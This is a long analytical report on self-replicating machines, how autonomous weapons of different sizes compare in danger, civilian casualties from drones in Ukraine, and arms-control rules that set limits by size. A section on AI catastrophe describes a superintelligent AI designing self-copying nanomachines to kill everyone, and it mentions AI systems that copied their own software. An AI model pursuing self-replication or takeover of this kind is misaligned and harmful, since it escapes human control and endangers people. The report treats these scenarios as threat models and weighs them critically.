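In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturing things atom by atom does not require free-living replicators. They accepted that physics allows runaway replicators but said that nobody could build them with the tools of the time. A fixed factory could make useful products, including parts for another factory, from purified chemicals that people supply. Similarly, a printer that could print another printer would still need somebody to supply ink and plug it in, so it could not spread on its own.

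This removes the main commercial reason to build free-living replicators, but someone who wanted a weapon might still have a reason to build them. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried that such factories would make enormous numbers of powerful weapons that do not copy themselves. That is closer to Russell's concern about cheap drones.

An engineer who built free-living replicators could add a counter that stops them after a set number of generations. Suppose the counter fails in one copy out of a trillion. After 20 doublings there are about a million machines, and the chance that any of them has a faulty counter is about one in a million. After 50 doublings, about 1,100 have faulty counters, and each could start the growth again. A drone factory could ignore a fault that rare, but the maker of a replicator would have to stop the copying early or add several independent safeguards.

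### What can copy itself in 2026

The artificial systems that copy themselves today all depend on people for the difficult parts. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes robots that assemble copies of themselves from spare modules, each of which already contains motors, a battery and a small computer. A person steers the parent robot to each module in turn, magnets attach the module, and the finished copy separates from the parent. A three-module robot and a five-module robot each did this once, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether the copies can make copies. Even if they can, 1,000 modules could become at most 200 five-module robots, so the number of robots is still limited by how many modules people can afford.

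Biologists have come closer to building a machine that copies itself. *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (University of Minnesota, 2026) describes SpudCell, a cell that researchers assembled from non-living chemicals and announced in July 2026. It grows, copies its DNA and divides. *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch* (Hunt, 2026) reports that each generation takes about 12 hours at 30 °C, compared with 30 minutes for the common bacterium *E. coli*. Kate Adamala, who led the team with Aaron Engelhart, calls SpudCell "an incredibly wimpy organism". The work had not yet been peer-reviewed when the team announced it.

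SpudCell cannot make its own ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The researchers take them from *E. coli* and supply them along with food. Scientific American reports that the cells falter after about five rounds of division, for reasons still unclear. Five doublings turn one cell into 32 in two and a half days. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) says the cell has no defences and no good way to remove waste. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* stresses that it needs scientists' help to grow and divide. It could not compete with ordinary bacteria in a pond.

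Xenobots, tiny robots made from living frog cells, can move around a dish and form new xenobots when researchers provide fresh stem cells, according to *Mind the matter*. Sam Kriegman, one of their makers, describes the work in Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots* as essentially putting the right material into the right shape. That is possible because the material is already alive and has its own machinery. The salt-grain-sized robots from Pennsylvania and Michigan cannot copy themselves, and the AI systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) copied only their software.

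Bacteria gather raw materials and make all their own parts without help. No machine built so far, including these systems, can do both.

### Self-copying machines in arguments about AI catastrophe

Some people who think that advanced AI could kill everyone describe small self-copying machines as one way it might do so. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, described tiny solar-powered machines that copy themselves using elements in the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly that an AI far more intelligent than people would find some way to defeat them, even if nobody can predict how. They point to living cells as proof that tiny self-copying factories are physically possible.

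In this argument, a very intelligent AI, probably running in a large data centre, designs the machines. The machines themselves could be as mindless as bacteria, so the argument doesn't show that putting intelligence into a small machine makes it more dangerous.

Several chemists have doubted that anyone could build machines like Drexler's. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular arms would be too thick to work together in the tiny space where a reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they were moving. Drexler answered that ribosomes already build complicated molecules to order without such arms. Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make, and asked where Drexler's machines would get them. SpudCell illustrates both sides of the dispute, since its ribosomes build proteins to order but the researchers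 have to supply the ribosomes.

Other critics doubt that an AI could design such a machine without years of failed experiments. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. Nobody can settle this by looking at today's systems. If a chemist can't see how to build something, that is only weak evidence that a much better chemist couldn't. But living cells are also weak evidence that a machine could overwhelm all other life, because bacteria have competed for billions of years and none has consumed everything else. Evolution can only reach designs through a series of small working steps, so better ones may exist, but cells don't show that they do.

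### Size, intelligence or copying?

A machine doesn't need intelligence to copy itself. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) describes a scheme that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for machines in a simulated grid. One part of the machine, the constructor, builds any machine from its description, and another part copies the description, but neither has to understand what it is doing. If the machine receives a description of itself, it builds a second machine and gives it a copy of the description, so the second machine can do the same. Later researchers found much simpler patterns that copy themselves, though simulated machines don't have to gather building material as physical ones would.

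The smallpox virus also had no intelligence, but it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Freitas thinks the greatest near-term risk would come from simple replicators that have a single behaviour and feed on one plentiful material, such as road asphalt. Intelligence could help a replicator find different kinds of food or avoid a defence, but evolution can sometimes do this too. If some copying errors are harmless and the copies inherit them, successful variants spread, as happens when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Hayles explains that Lem's automata in *The Invincible* became small through evolution.

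A self-copying machine can also be large. In 1980 a NASA study group described a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would build a copy of itself in a year. One such factory and its copies would reach a billion tonnes in 23 or 24 years. That is much slower than Drexler's replicator, and size is part of the reason. If two machines move their arms at the same speed, the one that is a tenth as long finishes each movement in a tenth of the time. If its parts are also a tenth as long, it needs the same number of movements to build a copy, so it copies itself ten times as fast.

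A danger differs in kind, by the test used here, if a limit on harm disappears. Self-copying would make that difference because it would remove the limit set by money and factories, leaving only the much higher limits set by energy, materials and heat. Small size would make the danger worse, because the copies would be faster to build and harder to find. A government would have plenty of time to find and destroy a 100-tonne factory that took a year to copy itself, but it might not have enough time to do the same to a replicator the size of a bacterium, even if the replicator was unintelligent.

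## The harm that large machines do and small ones cannot

Heavy machines that steer themselves already carry passengers and missiles, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself from nearby materials. Those who worry more about large machines point out that a single large machine can kill hundreds of people, so its owner doesn't need a fleet.

### Energy in one machine

A body of mass m moving at speed v carries an energy of

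E = ½ × m × v²

A 30-tonne truck at 25 m/s (90 km/h) carries about 9.4 million joules of kinetic energy. A 250 g drone at 15 m/s carries about 28 joules. It would take over 330,000 of these drones to match the truck's energy. Together they would weigh 83 tonnes, nearly three times as much as the truck, because they move more slowly.

A moving truck has far more energy than it takes to kill one person, so it keeps going after the first collision. In 2016 a man drove a 19-tonne truck through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. An unarmed 250 g drone can cut or blind somebody but rarely kills.

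Explosives narrow the gap, because a kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules. An FPV drone with a 1 kg charge therefore delivers nearly half as much energy as the truck. But a truck is dangerous even without explosives, which matters for accidents and sabotage. Somebody who took over a driverless truck's software would control 9.4 million joules, compared with 28 joules for a small camera drone.

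A software fault can do much more damage in a heavy machine than in a light one. A fault in a 27 g quadcopter might break a propeller, but a similar fault in Boeing's 737 MAX led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The aircraft's software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the airflow over the aircraft. When the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, even though the pilots tried to correct it.

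Ships carry more energy than trucks, even at low speed. In 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power and hit a bridge in Baltimore at about 3 m/s. The bridge collapsed and six workers died. A 100,000-tonne ship at that speed carries 450 million joules, as much as 48 of the trucks. A steering fault in an autonomous ship could have the same result, although software didn't cause the *Dali* accident.

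The owner of a large machine can do more to prevent such faults. A second sensor adds almost nothing to the price of an airliner, but it may take up much of a very small drone's spare payload. The 737 MAX crashes show that owners and manufacturers don't always take the precautions they can afford.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best accident data on large autonomous machines. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million miles. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, whoever was at fault. Alvarez (2026) puts the differences at 45 serious crashes and 707 injury crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 48 and 860 over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 3 and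 155.

Waymo did the analysis itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Even 220 million miles is too few to judge how often rare disasters happen. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had only two or three fatal crashes over that distance.

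If Waymo's figures are roughly right, intelligence made a large machine safer, because the software replaced drivers who crashed more often. In the interaction formula, the term for the danger that intelligence adds to a large machine is then negative. This supports the claim about small machines, which is only that intelligence adds more danger to them than to large ones. A Waymo taxi can still do far more damage in a collision than a small drone.

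Driverless cars can share a fault, as the drones in a swarm can, and each car is heavy enough to kill a child. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company installed a software fix across its whole fleet in November 2025. A year later the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and Waymo's earlier recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

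Limiting speed greatly reduces the danger from a heavy machine. In 43 crash reports about Tesla's robotaxis, which avoid highways, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). A Tesla test car with a human driver on board crashed at 53 mph while its driver-assistance system was on. A car has about 2,800 times as much kinetic energy at that speed as at 1 mph, so Tesla's low-speed record is weak evidence of how safe its cars would be on highways.

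### Range, endurance and nuclear weapons

Most small aircraft can threaten only people near their launch point. Of the 152 types in the Dortmund physicists' database, Altmann and Suter count 13 with a range of more than 25 km. Only one of those, the Ukrainian Comandor, can carry a weapon. It is a 1.5 m aircraft with a jet engine, a range of 400 km and a payload of 50 kg. A drone with a range of 30 km can reach an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. One with a range of 1,000 km could reach an area over 1,100 times as large, which might include several capital cities.

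Large aircraft can also wait for a target. A Reaper can stay in the air for more than a day, so it can circle until somebody leaves a building. A drone with a one-hour battery would need a replacement every hour and a launch site nearby. A larger vehicle can carry small drones close to their target, as trucks did in Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, but police can search a truck.

The firmest limit on small machines is that most cannot carry nuclear weapons. Altmann and Suter say these weapons weigh far more than 100 kg, with a few exceptions such as American "nuclear land mines" of around 30 kg. Most small armed aircraft for which they have figures carry 2.5 kg or less. The Comandor could lift 30 kg, so an aircraft within the 2 m limit might carry one of the lightest nuclear weapons. But only a state with long experience of nuclear design could make such a light weapon, and that state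 would have better ways to deliver it.

A warhead with the force of 100,000 tonnes of TNT releases as much energy as 100 million charges of 1 kg. Ukraine claims to make 10 million drones a year, and at that rate it would take ten years to build enough to carry them. But by the cube-root rule, only about 215,000 of these charges, spread out evenly, would be needed to produce the same peak pressure over the same area. The pressure from a small charge lasts for a much shorter time, though, so it may only crack a wall that the warhead would flatten. The small charges also produce no fallout and far less heat. In theory, a vast number of small drones could kill as many people as one warhead, but no realistic number could destroy a city in a few seconds.

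### Large autonomous weapons

Several armed forces tested large uncrewed aircraft in 2025. Two American jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October. In December an MQ-28, a Boeing jet about 12 m long, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile in an Australian test. The missile weighs about 150 kg, three times the payload of the Comandor, which can carry far more than other small armed aircraft. At sea, DARPA has built the *Defiant*, a 55 m ship with no accommodation for a crew.

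US Air Force officials have said that a person will decide when their uncrewed jets use weapons. The Pentagon's looser directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each attack. The Harpy already attacks radars without such approval, and many ships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

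Even a single large weapon can be too fast for its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had little time to check. An army can check hundreds of proposed targets by adding reviewers, but extra people don't help much when a single decision must be made in less than a minute.

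Russia's Poseidon is the best-known uncrewed vehicle designed to carry a nuclear weapon. It is a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 m long, meant to cross an ocean and attack a coast. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its reactor running, but outsiders couldn't confirm how well it worked.

Russia has published little about how people would control Poseidon after launch. Ordinary radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so recalling it might be difficult or impossible. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but a missile reaches its target in about half an hour. Some estimates put Poseidon's speed at 100 km/h, at which a 7,000 km journey would take nearly three days. A ceasefire agreed on the first day might not stop it from destroying a city on the third. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the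 decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join that agreement.

### Altmann and Suter's assessment

Altmann and Suter judge small armed aircraft and missiles against criteria for deciding whether governments should restrict a weapon before armies come to depend on it. The table sorts their main points by which size of machine raises more concern.

| Criterion | Greater concern with large machines | Greater concern with small machines |
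|---|---|---|
| Arms-control treaties | They can undermine limits on nuclear weapons | They may count against limits meant for full-sized aircraft |
| Law of war | – | They have fewer sensors and are easier to mass-produce |
| Weapons of mass destruction | They can carry nuclear weapons, and enough chemicals to contaminate a wide area | – |
| Stability | They can strike deep inside a country and set off a wider war | They are harder to detect before a surprise attack |
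| Arms race | It has run for over two decades | It had only just begun in 2023 |
| Proliferation | They have spread between states for decades | People can pass them on in secret more easily |
| People and society | – | Criminals and terrorists could use them against chosen people |
| Environment | They can spill more fuel and other dangerous substances | – |

Altmann and Suter base much of their conclusion on stability. A crisis is unstable if each side fears that it will lose the war by waiting. Suppose two countries have autonomous aircraft watching each other at close range, and one mistakes a sudden turn for an attack. It fires, the other side's aircraft fire back, and the fighting spreads before either government has met. Small drones could start the same exchange, but Altmann and Suter expect it to stay local because the drones can't reach far enough or do enough damage to threaten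 a major power.

They allow one important exception, in which larger aircraft or missiles carry swarms or salvos of small weapons close to nuclear forces. Two years later, Ukraine used trucks to carry small drones close to Russian bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons, and attacked them. The attack didn't lead to nuclear war, but it makes their reassurance about stability harder to accept.

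Biological weapons are another exception to the idea that small machines can do only limited harm. Altmann and Suter warn that even the smallest aircraft could carry enough biological agent to affect large numbers of people. They cite a calculation in which a single release over a large American city kills about 123,000 people. International law already bans these weapons, but terrorists would ignore the ban. The aircraft would need very little intelligence, because the deaths would come from the biological agent.

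Altmann and Suter also consider small machines more dangerous because they are easier to get hold of. A quadcopter is easier to smuggle than a Reaper, and some parts can be printed from a digital file, so a seller may not have to ship them. Altmann and Suter expect terrorists to get more sophisticated drones from states than they could build themselves. Limits on what states develop would therefore also limit what terrorists could steal or buy.

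This helps explain why they want limits on small weapons even though they worry more about large ones. They would prefer to ban autonomous attack by machines of every size, and their weaker fallback is a minimum size for armed aircraft. Weapons are easier to restrict before armies rely on them, and armies did not yet rely on the smallest armed aircraft.

Altmann and Suter don't give the criteria scores or weights. Their conclusion that large machines raise stronger concerns makes sense if the main danger is war between major powers, especially nuclear war. A police chief who worries mainly about assassinations could accept every row of the table and reach the opposite conclusion. Their report is also from March 2023, before Ukraine and Russia were making small drones by the million, so it probably understates the arms race in small machines.

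### Civilian casualties in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine allows a comparison of recorded harm. The figures for October 2026 come from *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, and those for 2025 come from a UN update on ReliefWeb. Each cell gives the number of civilians killed, then the number injured.

| Weapon | 2025 | October 2026 |
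|---|---|---|
| Missiles and long-range drones | 686; 4,451 | 177; 1,108 |
| Glide bombs dropped by aircraft | – | 92; 331 |
| Short-range drones | 580; 3,295 | 68; 380 |
| All weapons | 2,526; 12,162 | 372; 1,981 |

In October, missiles, long-range drones and glide bombs together killed 269 civilians, almost four times as many as short-range drones. The gap had been much smaller in 2025, when missiles and long-range drones killed 18% more people than short-range drones.

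Casualty figures for a single month can be misleading. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that short-range drones killed 111 civilians and injured 710 in July 2026, the worst month of the war for casualties from these drones. The UN mission says the lower October figures for the Kherson region may partly reflect a temporary local ceasefire. All these figures are minimums, because the monitors count only cases they can verify and have little access to Russian-held territory.

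About one in seven people hurt by short-range drones died, and the share was about the same for long-range weapons. More than one in five people hurt by glide bombs died. Long-range weapons kill more people overall because they reach crowded cities and often hurt many people at once.

On 29 October a jet-powered drone reportedly killed 15 people and injured 14 on a railway platform in Dnipro (Interfax-Ukraine's *UN reports record rise in civilian casualties in Ukraine*, 2026). But a small drone can do similar harm where people are close together. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN monitoring mission, describes an April 2025 attack on a bus in Marhanets that killed 10 people and injured 57.

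The difference in deaths per machine is probably much larger than the difference in total deaths. Russia launched an average of about 5,900 Shahed-type drones a month in the first seven months of 2026. If it also used 100,000 short-range drones a month, which is only a guess, October's figures would mean one civilian death for roughly every 1,500 short-range drones. The long-range weapons killed one civilian for every 33 Shaheds, though missiles caused some of those deaths. The gap in deaths per dollar could be close to zero, because 100,000 drones at $500 each cost less than half as much as 5,900 Shaheds at $20,000 each.

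Civilian deaths are also a poor measure of the total harm these weapons do. The UN figures leave out soldiers, who are the main targets of short-range drones. Most civilians in Ukraine live beyond the range of these drones, but nearer the front the drones cause most of the civilian casualties, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026).

### The people flying the small drones

People flew most of these short-range drones. *Deadly Drones* describes them as remote-controlled aircraft, most of which send live video to an operator. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (United Nations in Ukraine, December 2025) says they were still mainly first-person-view models. A few followed preprogrammed routes.

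The drone operators could often see whom they were attacking. In October 2024, a 68-year-old man near Kherson noticed a drone following his car. He got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, but the operator dropped a shell on him. He survived. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes in two areas around Kherson that appeared to target civilians deliberately, and concluded from videos that the operators knew what they were hitting.

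Better cameras and more accurate guidance did not protect these people. The UN mission found that about two-thirds of the civilians hurt by short-range drones were men, a higher share than for artillery or aerial bombs, and suggested that operators may have assumed that men were soldiers. Software could also classify men as soldiers, but in many of these attacks the problem was the operator's choice.

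The short-range drone figures therefore belong under "piloted" in the interaction formula. They show how much harm small machines can do when people pilot them, but little about what onboard intelligence would add. The figures for large weapons don't measure that either, because the basic Shahed flies to fixed coordinates and crewed aircraft drop the glide bombs.

If autonomous software doubled the hit rate of short-range drones and nothing else changed, October's 68 civilian deaths would become about 136, still fewer than the 177 from missiles and long-range drones. Matching the 269 deaths from all the large weapons would also take about twice as many flights. An army that no longer needed a trained pilot for each drone might manage that quite easily if it could get enough drones.

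## Laws and treaties that set limits by size

Most laws and treaties with size thresholds are stricter about larger machines. They were written out of concern about nuclear missiles, tank armies and aircraft that fall on bystanders, and in each case a heavier machine can do more harm. A small machine usually stays below the threshold, even if its owner has many others.

### Thresholds that small machines stay below

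Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, 35 countries agree to limit exports of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports in Category I, which covers anything that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Altmann and Suter explain that 500 kg is an estimate of the weight of a country's first nuclear weapon. Category II, where members may be less strict, includes machines that can fly 300 km, whatever their payload. Of the 152 small aircraft in the Dortmund database, only the Comandor, the Ukrainian jet drone with a range of 400 km, can fly at least 300 km.

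These thresholds apply to each machine separately. A Shahed carries roughly 50 kg for well over 1,000 km, so it belongs in Category II, although ten Shaheds can deliver as much explosive as one Category I missile. Restricting each machine separately makes sense for nuclear weapons, because nobody can divide a 500 kg nuclear bomb among ten drones, but it makes less sense for ordinary explosives, which often damage a larger area when spread out.

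One Category II rule covers drones of any range that can spray more than 20 litres of liquid. That much water weighs 20 kg, and the Comandor is again the only aircraft in the database that could carry it. Altmann and Suter say that contaminating a large area takes hundreds of kilograms of a chemical weapon but only a tiny amount of a biological one, so this rule is a much better safeguard against chemical attacks than biological ones.

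Civil drone rules are often looser for drones under 250 g. In the United States, hobbyists don't have to register drones this light, and in the European Union people can fly them without taking the online test required for heavier ones. Britain lowered its threshold for such a test to 100 g in January 2026.

The American figure began as an estimate of what happens when a drone falls on somebody's head. In 2015 a task force advising the aviation regulator assumed that an impact of 80 joules kills about 30% of the people it hits. A 250 g drone falling at 25 m/s has an energy of

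½ × 0.25 × 25² = 78 J

The task force also allowed for how rarely drones would fail and hit someone, and estimated less than one death per 20 million flying hours. That is a reasonable basis for deciding which hobbyists must register, but it covers only unarmed drones that fall by accident. If somebody deliberately flew a hundred armed drones at a crowd, the estimate would not apply, and other laws, such as those on explosives and murder, would have to cover the attack.

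The UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which governments report the weapons they import and export, sets a minimum range of 25 km for its missile category. In 2023, Altmann and Suter described this category as including remotely piloted aircraft but not autonomous ones, so replacing a drone's pilot with software could remove it from the category.

### When a tiny drone counts as a combat aircraft

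The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, guns, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each alliance could have. A tank must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes to count, and a "heavy armament combat vehicle" at least 6 tonnes. A 500 kg armed ground robot is therefore exempt from both limits.

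The treaty gives no minimum weight for combat aircraft or helicopters, and its definitions don't mention a crew. Altmann and Suter conclude that an armed drone of any size would count. An alliance at its ceiling of 6,800 combat aircraft would then have to scrap a fighter jet for every armed drone with wings that it added, even one the size of a sparrow. Ukraine claims to make drones at a rate of about 6,800 every six hours, although some are unarmed and many are multicopters, which would come under the helicopter rules.

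The negotiators probably saw no need for a minimum, since combat aircraft in 1990 weighed tonnes. Taken literally, their definition limits small drones very strictly. But Altmann and Suter think armed forces are unlikely to accept it, so large numbers of small drones would endanger the treaty unless governments changed the definitions. They suggest separate categories for small armed drones, with different limits based on wing type and size or payload.

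The problem has no practical effect now, because Russia left the treaty in 2023 and NATO's members then suspended it. But the UN Register has a similar gap. A government that exports 10,000 palm-sized armed drones with wings should report the same number, in the same category, as one that exports 10,000 Reapers, even though each Reaper weighs tens of thousands of times as much.

### Why the cluster-munitions treaty favours sensors

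The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) is the main exception, because it is stricter about small explosives than large ones. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. The treaty bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each, but Article 2 exempts a weapon that meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
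- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each can also deactivate itself electronically.

The number of submunitions matters mainly because some fail to explode. The M26, an American artillery rocket from the Cold War, scatters 644 bomblets. If 5% of them fail, 32 remain on the ground, where a farmer or a child may set one off years later. At the same failure rate, a weapon with nine submunitions leaves fewer than one on average, and self-deactivation makes any that fail less dangerous. The minimum weight leaves room for a sensor and the electronics that deactivate the submunition.

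Sensing counts in a weapon's favour because an ordinary bomblet explodes wherever it lands, whether on a tank or in a home. A submunition that searches for a tank, and destroys itself if it doesn't find one, should harm fewer bystanders because a sensor, rather than chance, determines what it hits. But in an autonomous drone, software often replaces a pilot, who can usually judge a target better. The same sensor could therefore make a bomblet safer for civilians and an FPV drone more dangerous to them, although the attacks around Kherson show that a pilot doesn't guarantee restraint.

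The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that contain too many explosive warheads, even if each warhead has a sensor. It therefore bans the American CBU-105 bomb, which releases 40 warheads, each with a sensor to detect vehicles. Investigators found some of these warheads unexploded in Yemen in 2015, which supports the negotiators' decision not to rely on sensors alone.

The comparison with drones works well for unexploded charges. A million attacks would leave about 100,000 unexploded charges at the failure rate of roughly 10% in Jajcay's sorties. Requiring charges to deactivate themselves would help, whatever the size of the drone.

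The treaty works less well for limiting the search for targets. Each submunition from a modern anti-tank shell scans about three hectares as it falls, over a place that a gunner has chosen. An FPV drone with a range of 10 km can reach about 314 square kilometres, roughly 10,000 times as much, so it might come across many more people and vehicles that it could mistake for a target. The treaty also doesn't specify how well a submunition must tell a tank from a school bus.

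Most drones fall outside the treaty because a drone that takes off by itself isn't a submunition. A missile that released small explosive drones might count as a cluster munition, but its owner could claim the exemption if the missile carried nine drones of 5 kg each, with the required sensors and shutdown features. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have never joined the treaty.

### Minimum sizes for armed aircraft

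Altmann and Suter would prefer to ban autonomous attack by weapons of any size. Their second choice is to ban swarms of autonomous weapons, and their third is to limit how many members a swarm has, and their size, range and weapons. If governments refuse all three, Altmann and Suter propose a minimum size for armed aircraft and missiles, with three possible levels. The missile sizes are diameters, and the counts come from the Dortmund databases of 2021.

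| Minimum size | Armed aircraft it would remove | Missiles it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m for aircraft, 69 mm for missiles | 24 types, 19 of them deployed or on sale | 45 types deployed or on sale |
| 0.2 m and 40 mm | None yet; it would prevent palm-sized weapons | 8 deployed types |
| 0.1 m and 20 mm | None yet; it would prevent insect-like weapons | Future pencil-sized missiles |

The 2 m limit would be far more drastic now than in 2021, because it would ban the FPV drones that Ukraine and Russia build in huge numbers. Neither country is likely to give them up during the war or soon after it. A 0.2 m limit would be easier to accept because most FPV drones, at 18–30 cm along each side, would remain legal, while weapons like the one in *Slaughterbots* would be banned. Altmann and Suter expect more resistance to the same limit for missiles, because armies already have some that small.

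A 1995 agreement on blinding lasers has been cited as a successful early ban. It bans using or transferring these weapons, but not developing or owning them. Governments still never deployed them, and even stopped developing them. Armies had not come to depend on blinding lasers. They don't depend on palm-sized armed drones either, but they now depend on slightly larger ones.

A minimum size for armed drones would still let shops sell small unarmed ones. Many Ukrainians have attached explosives to camera drones such as the DJI Mavic, which is 38 cm across. An army could keep thousands of unarmed drones, pass every inspection and arm them when a war began. Altmann and Suter suggest limiting the number of small drones, partly to deal with such conversions, but a government would struggle to count the drones its citizens own.

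Terrorists would also ignore the limit, although a 2 m limit would stop them getting advanced small drones from states. Altmann and Suter admit that the 0.1 m limit would do little to restrict them, because they can already convert larger hobby drones.

A minimum size could also encourage manufacturers to build more powerful weapons. If an army replaced a 0.7 m drone with a 2.1 m one of the same shape, the new drone would be legal and, by the cube rule, could carry about 27 times as much. It would be harder to hide and more expensive, so the army would probably buy fewer. This would be an improvement only if small drones are more dangerous than large ones for the same money.

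A limit on a whole swarm would raise the same question. Altmann and Suter mention Kallenborn's idea of a "swarm score", which would combine the number of machines with their size and weapons. Suppose a treaty allowed an army 1,000 points, at one point per kilogram of explosive. The army could have 1,000 drones with 1 kg each, or 20 with 50 kg each. But the area that a blast damages grows more slowly than the mass of the charge. If points depended on area instead, and a 1 kg drone still scored one point, the 20 large drones would score only about 270, and the army could have more than 70 of them. Negotiators would have to agree how dangerous a small machine is compared with a large one before they could choose a formula.

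A minimum size has one clear advantage, which is that an inspector can check it with a tape measure.

### Proving human control afterwards

A ban on autonomous attack is much harder to check, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without a person in control. Altmann and Suter think no army would let foreign inspectors read its software, and the army could change the software once they had left. They favour checking individual attacks afterwards, using a method that Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013:

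1. During each attack, the army records the sensor data, the radio messages and everything the operator does.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that would come out completely different if anyone altered the record.
3. The army keeps the record and sends only the hash to a treaty organisation.
4. If the organisation later has doubts about the attack, it asks for the record and calculates the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since the army sent the first one.

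Nobody can work out the record from the hash, so the army gives away no secrets unless the organisation asks for them. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for 10 million attacks would need 320 megabytes, which would fit easily on a phone.

Large numbers of drones don't defeat this method in the way that they defeat the approval of each attack. Suppose a country allows its drones to attack autonomously 1% of the time, and the organisation inspects k records chosen at random. If it can recognise an autonomous attack from the record, the chance that it finds at least one is

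1 − 0.99^k

With 300 records, the chance is about 95%, and this hardly changes whether the country carried out 10,000 attacks or 10 million.

The main weakness is that an army could make a false record before calculating the hash, or send nothing for an attack it wanted to hide. A short deadline would leave less time to invent a record. Inspectors could find missing records only by connecting wreckage or witnesses to a particular attack, which would be hard on a battlefield that hundreds of drones cross every day.

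A genuine record may also show very little human control. For example, it might show that a person approved every attack but spent only three seconds on each. Governments would still have to agree on whether that was enough.

### Keeping large quantities off the market

Russell thinks a ban on autonomous weapons could work even if some people broke it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interview by Crowder (2017), he says that anyone who wants a few dozen armed drones may as well use human pilots, who were more effective at the time, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for an attack with tens of thousands of drones. A ban therefore doesn't have to stop every workshop from making a few autonomous weapons, because in his words "the whole point is you keep large quantities off the market".

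Russell compares this to the ban on chemical weapons. Recipes for them are easy to find, but nobody mass-produces them, partly because chemical companies must know who their customers are before they ship hundreds of tonnes of an ingredient. He wants drone makers to check their customers and report large orders in the same way. He considers the treaty on biological weapons weaker because it has no such duties for industry and no system of verification. He also wants each drone to have a built-in kill switch and a limit on where it can fly, though he accepts that people can defeat any such protection.

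This argument would apply to machines of any size, so it fits the earlier finding that the danger comes mainly from number. But drones differ from chemical weapons in two ways. Armies have found small drones extremely useful, so they have a much stronger reason to resist a ban. And someone who has legally bought 10,000 piloted drones might make them autonomous by copying one program, whereas someone who wants 500 tonnes of a chemical has to get all of it.

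Sellers could report large orders for piloted drones as well. An order for 10,000 would be normal in Ukraine, where the army buys far more, but it would stand out in a country at peace. A buyer might split that order into a hundred orders of 100, so the sellers would have to pool their reports.

Russell also suggests a partial ban that covers weapons aimed at people but allows autonomy in submarine warfare and air combat, where mass killing is less of a risk. This would restrict small machines more than large ones without mentioning size, because a small charge can kill a person but often can't destroy a tank. In 2017 he thought any ban within ten years was less likely than not.

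### The November 2026 Review Conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible new instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries supported the text.

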